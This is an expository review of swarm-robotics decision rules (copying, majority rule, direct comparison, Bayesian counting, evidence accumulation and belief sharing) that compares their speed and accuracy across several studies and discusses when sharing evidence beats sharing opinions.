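Direct comparison was clearly the best rule on the easy floor. On the hard floor it took four times as long as on the easy one, while majority rule took only a third longer but chose wrongly in five of 15 runs. The experiment cannot show that direct comparison is more accurate than copying, because a rule with a true success rate as low as 78% could plausibly get all 15 runs right. Copying was probably lucky on the hard floor. The formula gives it a 69% chance of success with 20 well-mixed robots, and in simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, both copying and direct comparison were considerably less accurate than with the real robots.

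The rules also ranked differently for speed in the simulations than with real robots. Majority rule was faster than direct comparison even on the easy floor, and direct comparison was the slowest rule on the hard one. It also slowed down far more than the other rules when the swarm grew from 20 robots to 100. Valentini and colleagues suspect that noise explains why the real robots behaved differently. Some robots kept colliding, and others got stuck over one cell, which gave erratic estimates.

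A single large overestimate does more harm under direct comparison than under the weighted voter model, where it only makes a robot advertise for longer. In the version Shan and Mostaghim used, robots adopt the highest estimate among all their neighbours, so one mistaken robot could convert every robot around it. Swarms using this rule agreed quickly on one of the ten answers, but more time did little to reduce their remaining errors.

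### Robots that calculate probabilities

A robot that uses a Bayesian method calculates how likely each answer is, given its readings so far, and updates the result with each new one. *Bayes Bots* (Ebert, Gauci and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for Kilobots. Each robot counts the white and black readings that it takes itself or hears from neighbours, and uses the two counts to calculate the probability that most of the floor is white. The robot makes a final decision once the probability of either colour passes a threshold, such as 90%. It broadcasts only its own latest reading, numbered so that no listener counts it twice.

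The starting counts strongly affect how soon the robot decides. If both start at 1, which treats all proportions as equally likely, three white readings in a row give a 94% probability that the floor is mostly white, and the robot decides at once. On a floor that is 52% black, the first three readings are all white 11% of the time. If both counts start at 10, as if the robot had already seen nine tiles of each colour, three white readings give a probability of only 74%. Ebert and colleagues found that a low threshold reduced accuracy only slightly when the starting counts were high enough to prevent hasty decisions.

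They tested the Bayesian method with 100 simulated Kilobots that covered only 1.5% of their arena and could hear each other only at close range. For comparison, they also built a slower method that comes close to the central observer. In the slower method, each robot took 24 readings, about 2,400 in total, which took four minutes. The robots then wandered for more than seven hours, 99% of the total time, so that nearly every pair could meet and exchange counts directly, without relaying them through other robots. This method was right more than 90% of the time even when only 52% of the floor was white. Many settings of the Bayesian method were as accurate and took less time. Those settings were even faster on a floor that was 80% white, whereas the slower method always took the same time.

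The largest improvement came from positive feedback. A robot that had decided could broadcast its decision in place of its readings, and listeners counted each such message as a new reading, which deliberately double-counted evidence. Swarms split less often with feedback than without it, although the team had expected that feedback might divide them between early deciders with opposite opinions. On the hardest floor, accuracy without feedback stayed below 70%, and in many settings some robots were still undecided after 14 hours. With feedback, all robots had decided within five hours in every setting, and more of them were right.

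Robots also did better when they took readings less often. Frequent readings mostly came from the same patch of floor, so they made the robots more confident without giving them much new evidence.

Positive feedback makes it harder for a group to adapt when the floor changes, because robots that keep repeating a decision keep each other from revising it. Siemensma and colleagues therefore left it out of their method. A long record of readings also slows adaptation. If a robot has counted 700 white readings and 300 black ones when the floor changes from 70% white to 30%, it needs another 1,000 readings just to bring the two counts level.

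Their robots avoid this problem by keeping a running sum of how far new readings fall from the old average, minus a small allowance for chance. When the sum passes a threshold, the robot resets its counts. With an allowance of 0.05 per reading and a threshold of 10, the robot in the example would detect the change after about 29 readings. On an unchanged floor that is half white, it would raise a false alarm about once every 1,400 readings. The method stores only a few numbers, while one competing method must store every reading. In simulations with five robots that could all hear each other, it did better than two earlier Bayesian methods. With short-range communication, it did better only when the change was large.

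### Adding up evidence to a bound

Evidence accumulation comes from psychologists' models of how people decide. Each robot keeps a number that starts at zero. Evidence for black raises it and evidence for white lowers it, and the robot decides when the number passes an upper or lower bound. Sajko and Babič (2025), in *Evidence accumulation with adaptive weighting of social and personal information*, developed a version in which robots rely on their own readings at first and on information from other robots later.

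After exploring, a robot takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of time it spent over black to time it spent over white. If it spent 60% of the time over black, this is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The robot multiplies the result by a weight that starts at 5 and is divided by e (about 2.7) for every decided neighbour the robot has just heard. Its own evidence therefore adds 2.03 if no neighbour has decided, but only 0.10 if three have.

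The robot then adds its neighbours' evidence. It counts the neighbours that lean towards black and those that lean towards white, weights each side by how close it is to a decision, subtracts white from black, and raises the result to a power. With a power of 3, a lead of 1.5 adds 3.4 and a lead of 3 adds 27, so a few hesitant neighbours have little influence, but a large and confident majority can make the robot decide at once.

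The tests used 20 simulated robots and six floor patterns, and the robots had 400 seconds to agree. All the methods were perfect on the easiest floors, which were 80% white. The next table gives their accuracy for three of the patterns on the hardest floors, which were 55% white. The fixed version is the team's earlier method, which keeps the weight of social information constant.

| Pattern | Copying | Majority rule | Accumulation, fixed | Accumulation, adaptive |
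|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered tiles | 67% | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Blocks | 63% | 68% | 77% | 75% |
| Stripes | 32% | 84% | 74% | 75% |

Copying did badly mainly because Sajko and Babič counted undecided runs as wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of about 88% for 20 well-mixed copying robots with no deadline. The comparison is fair for a swarm that must decide in under seven minutes, but not for one that can wait.

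The adaptive version was slightly less accurate than the fixed one but much faster. On scattered tiles, it was 11 percentage points more accurate than majority rule but took 134 seconds instead of 106. On stripes, majority rule was the most accurate method, which shows that a richer message does not always help.

With the adaptive version, designers no longer need to know how hard the task is in order to set the social weight. They still have to choose the power, which Sajko and Babič did by trial on one of the hardest floors. The swarm never agreed when the power was below 1, and early mistakes set off cascades when it was 4 or higher. Sajko and Babič did not compare their method with direct comparison or a Bayesian method.

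### Sharing opinions or beliefs about danger

Evidence can also be scarce and dangerous to collect. Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated 50 robots that had to find the safer of two areas in which hazardous events occurred at random. On average, an event occurred every 20,000 time steps in the safer area, and every 10,000 (easy test) or 15,000 (hard test) in the other.

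The robots could not sense danger directly. Each robot waited in an area, timed how long the next event took, and recorded the number of events it had seen there and its total waiting time. It formed an opinion only when its estimates for the two areas were clearly different. The team compared robots that worked alone, robots that shared opinions and used majority rule to choose which area to visit next, and robots that did the same but also shared their event counts and waiting times.

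In 64 runs per setting, robots that worked alone or shared only opinions were always right once they reached consensus. Sharing opinions reduced the number of dangerous events the robots were exposed to in the easy test, but not clearly in the hard one. Robots that shared their numerical evidence were much faster. In the easy test, most of these swarms had formed opinions after about 400,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million when robots shared only opinions. But some of these faster swarms agreed on the more dangerous area.

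The way the robots combined their numbers may be partly to blame. Suppose one robot has seen 4 events in 40,000 steps and another has seen 6 in 80,000. A central observer would add these to get 10 events in 120,000 steps, but the robots averaged them, so each ended up with 5 events in 60,000 steps. Both then had the same errors but only half the combined evidence, and their later votes were no longer independent. Robots that shared only opinions kept their estimates separate, as scout bees do when they inspect a site themselves. The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about averaging beliefs, and a method that kept track of where evidence came from might do better.

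### When are opinions enough?

Richer messages take up more bandwidth. In the task with ten answers, messages for direct comparison were about twice as large as those for copying, and messages for belief sharing were about ten times as large as those for copying. Belief messages also get longer with each added option. In Bayes Bots, the robots keep messages short by sending single readings, but they must remember the last reading they heard from each sender.

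A designer also needs to know more about the task to use Bayesian robots than to use the weighted voter model, which needs only quality estimates whose errors average out. A Bayesian robot needs starting counts, a threshold and a suitable distance between readings, and its calculated confidence is wrong if the readings are correlated.

False reports can do more damage when robots share evidence than when they share opinions. Suppose 100 robots pool single readings on a floor that is 52% black. If four of them always report white, only 49.9% of the reported readings are black on average, and the swarm grows steadily more confident in the wrong answer. On a floor that is 66% black, it takes 25 such robots to mislead the swarm. If messages carry totals, a single robot can do the same harm. In 2,400 honest readings on the first floor, black leads by only 96 on average, so one robot that reports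 100 extra white readings can cancel the lead. When robots multiply beliefs, a robot that reports a probability of zero for the right answer can rule it out for every robot it reaches, unless the designer sets a minimum. A few stubborn robots can also keep a swarm from agreeing when robots copy each other's opinions, but majority rule limits each robot to one vote, whatever confidence it reports.

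The task matters most. On a two-coloured floor, every reading is evidence about both options, because a tile that is not black is white. A robot choosing a nest site, however, learns only about the site it is visiting. Shan and Mostaghim say their method would need changes for such tasks.

Simple opinion rules are therefore still better for robots that can measure only one option at a time, send only very short messages or cannot trust each other's reports. They also suit large swarms that can take many measurements quickly and safely. Sharing evidence is worthwhile when measurements are slow or dangerous, the options are close in quality, and robots can keep track of whose readings they have already counted.
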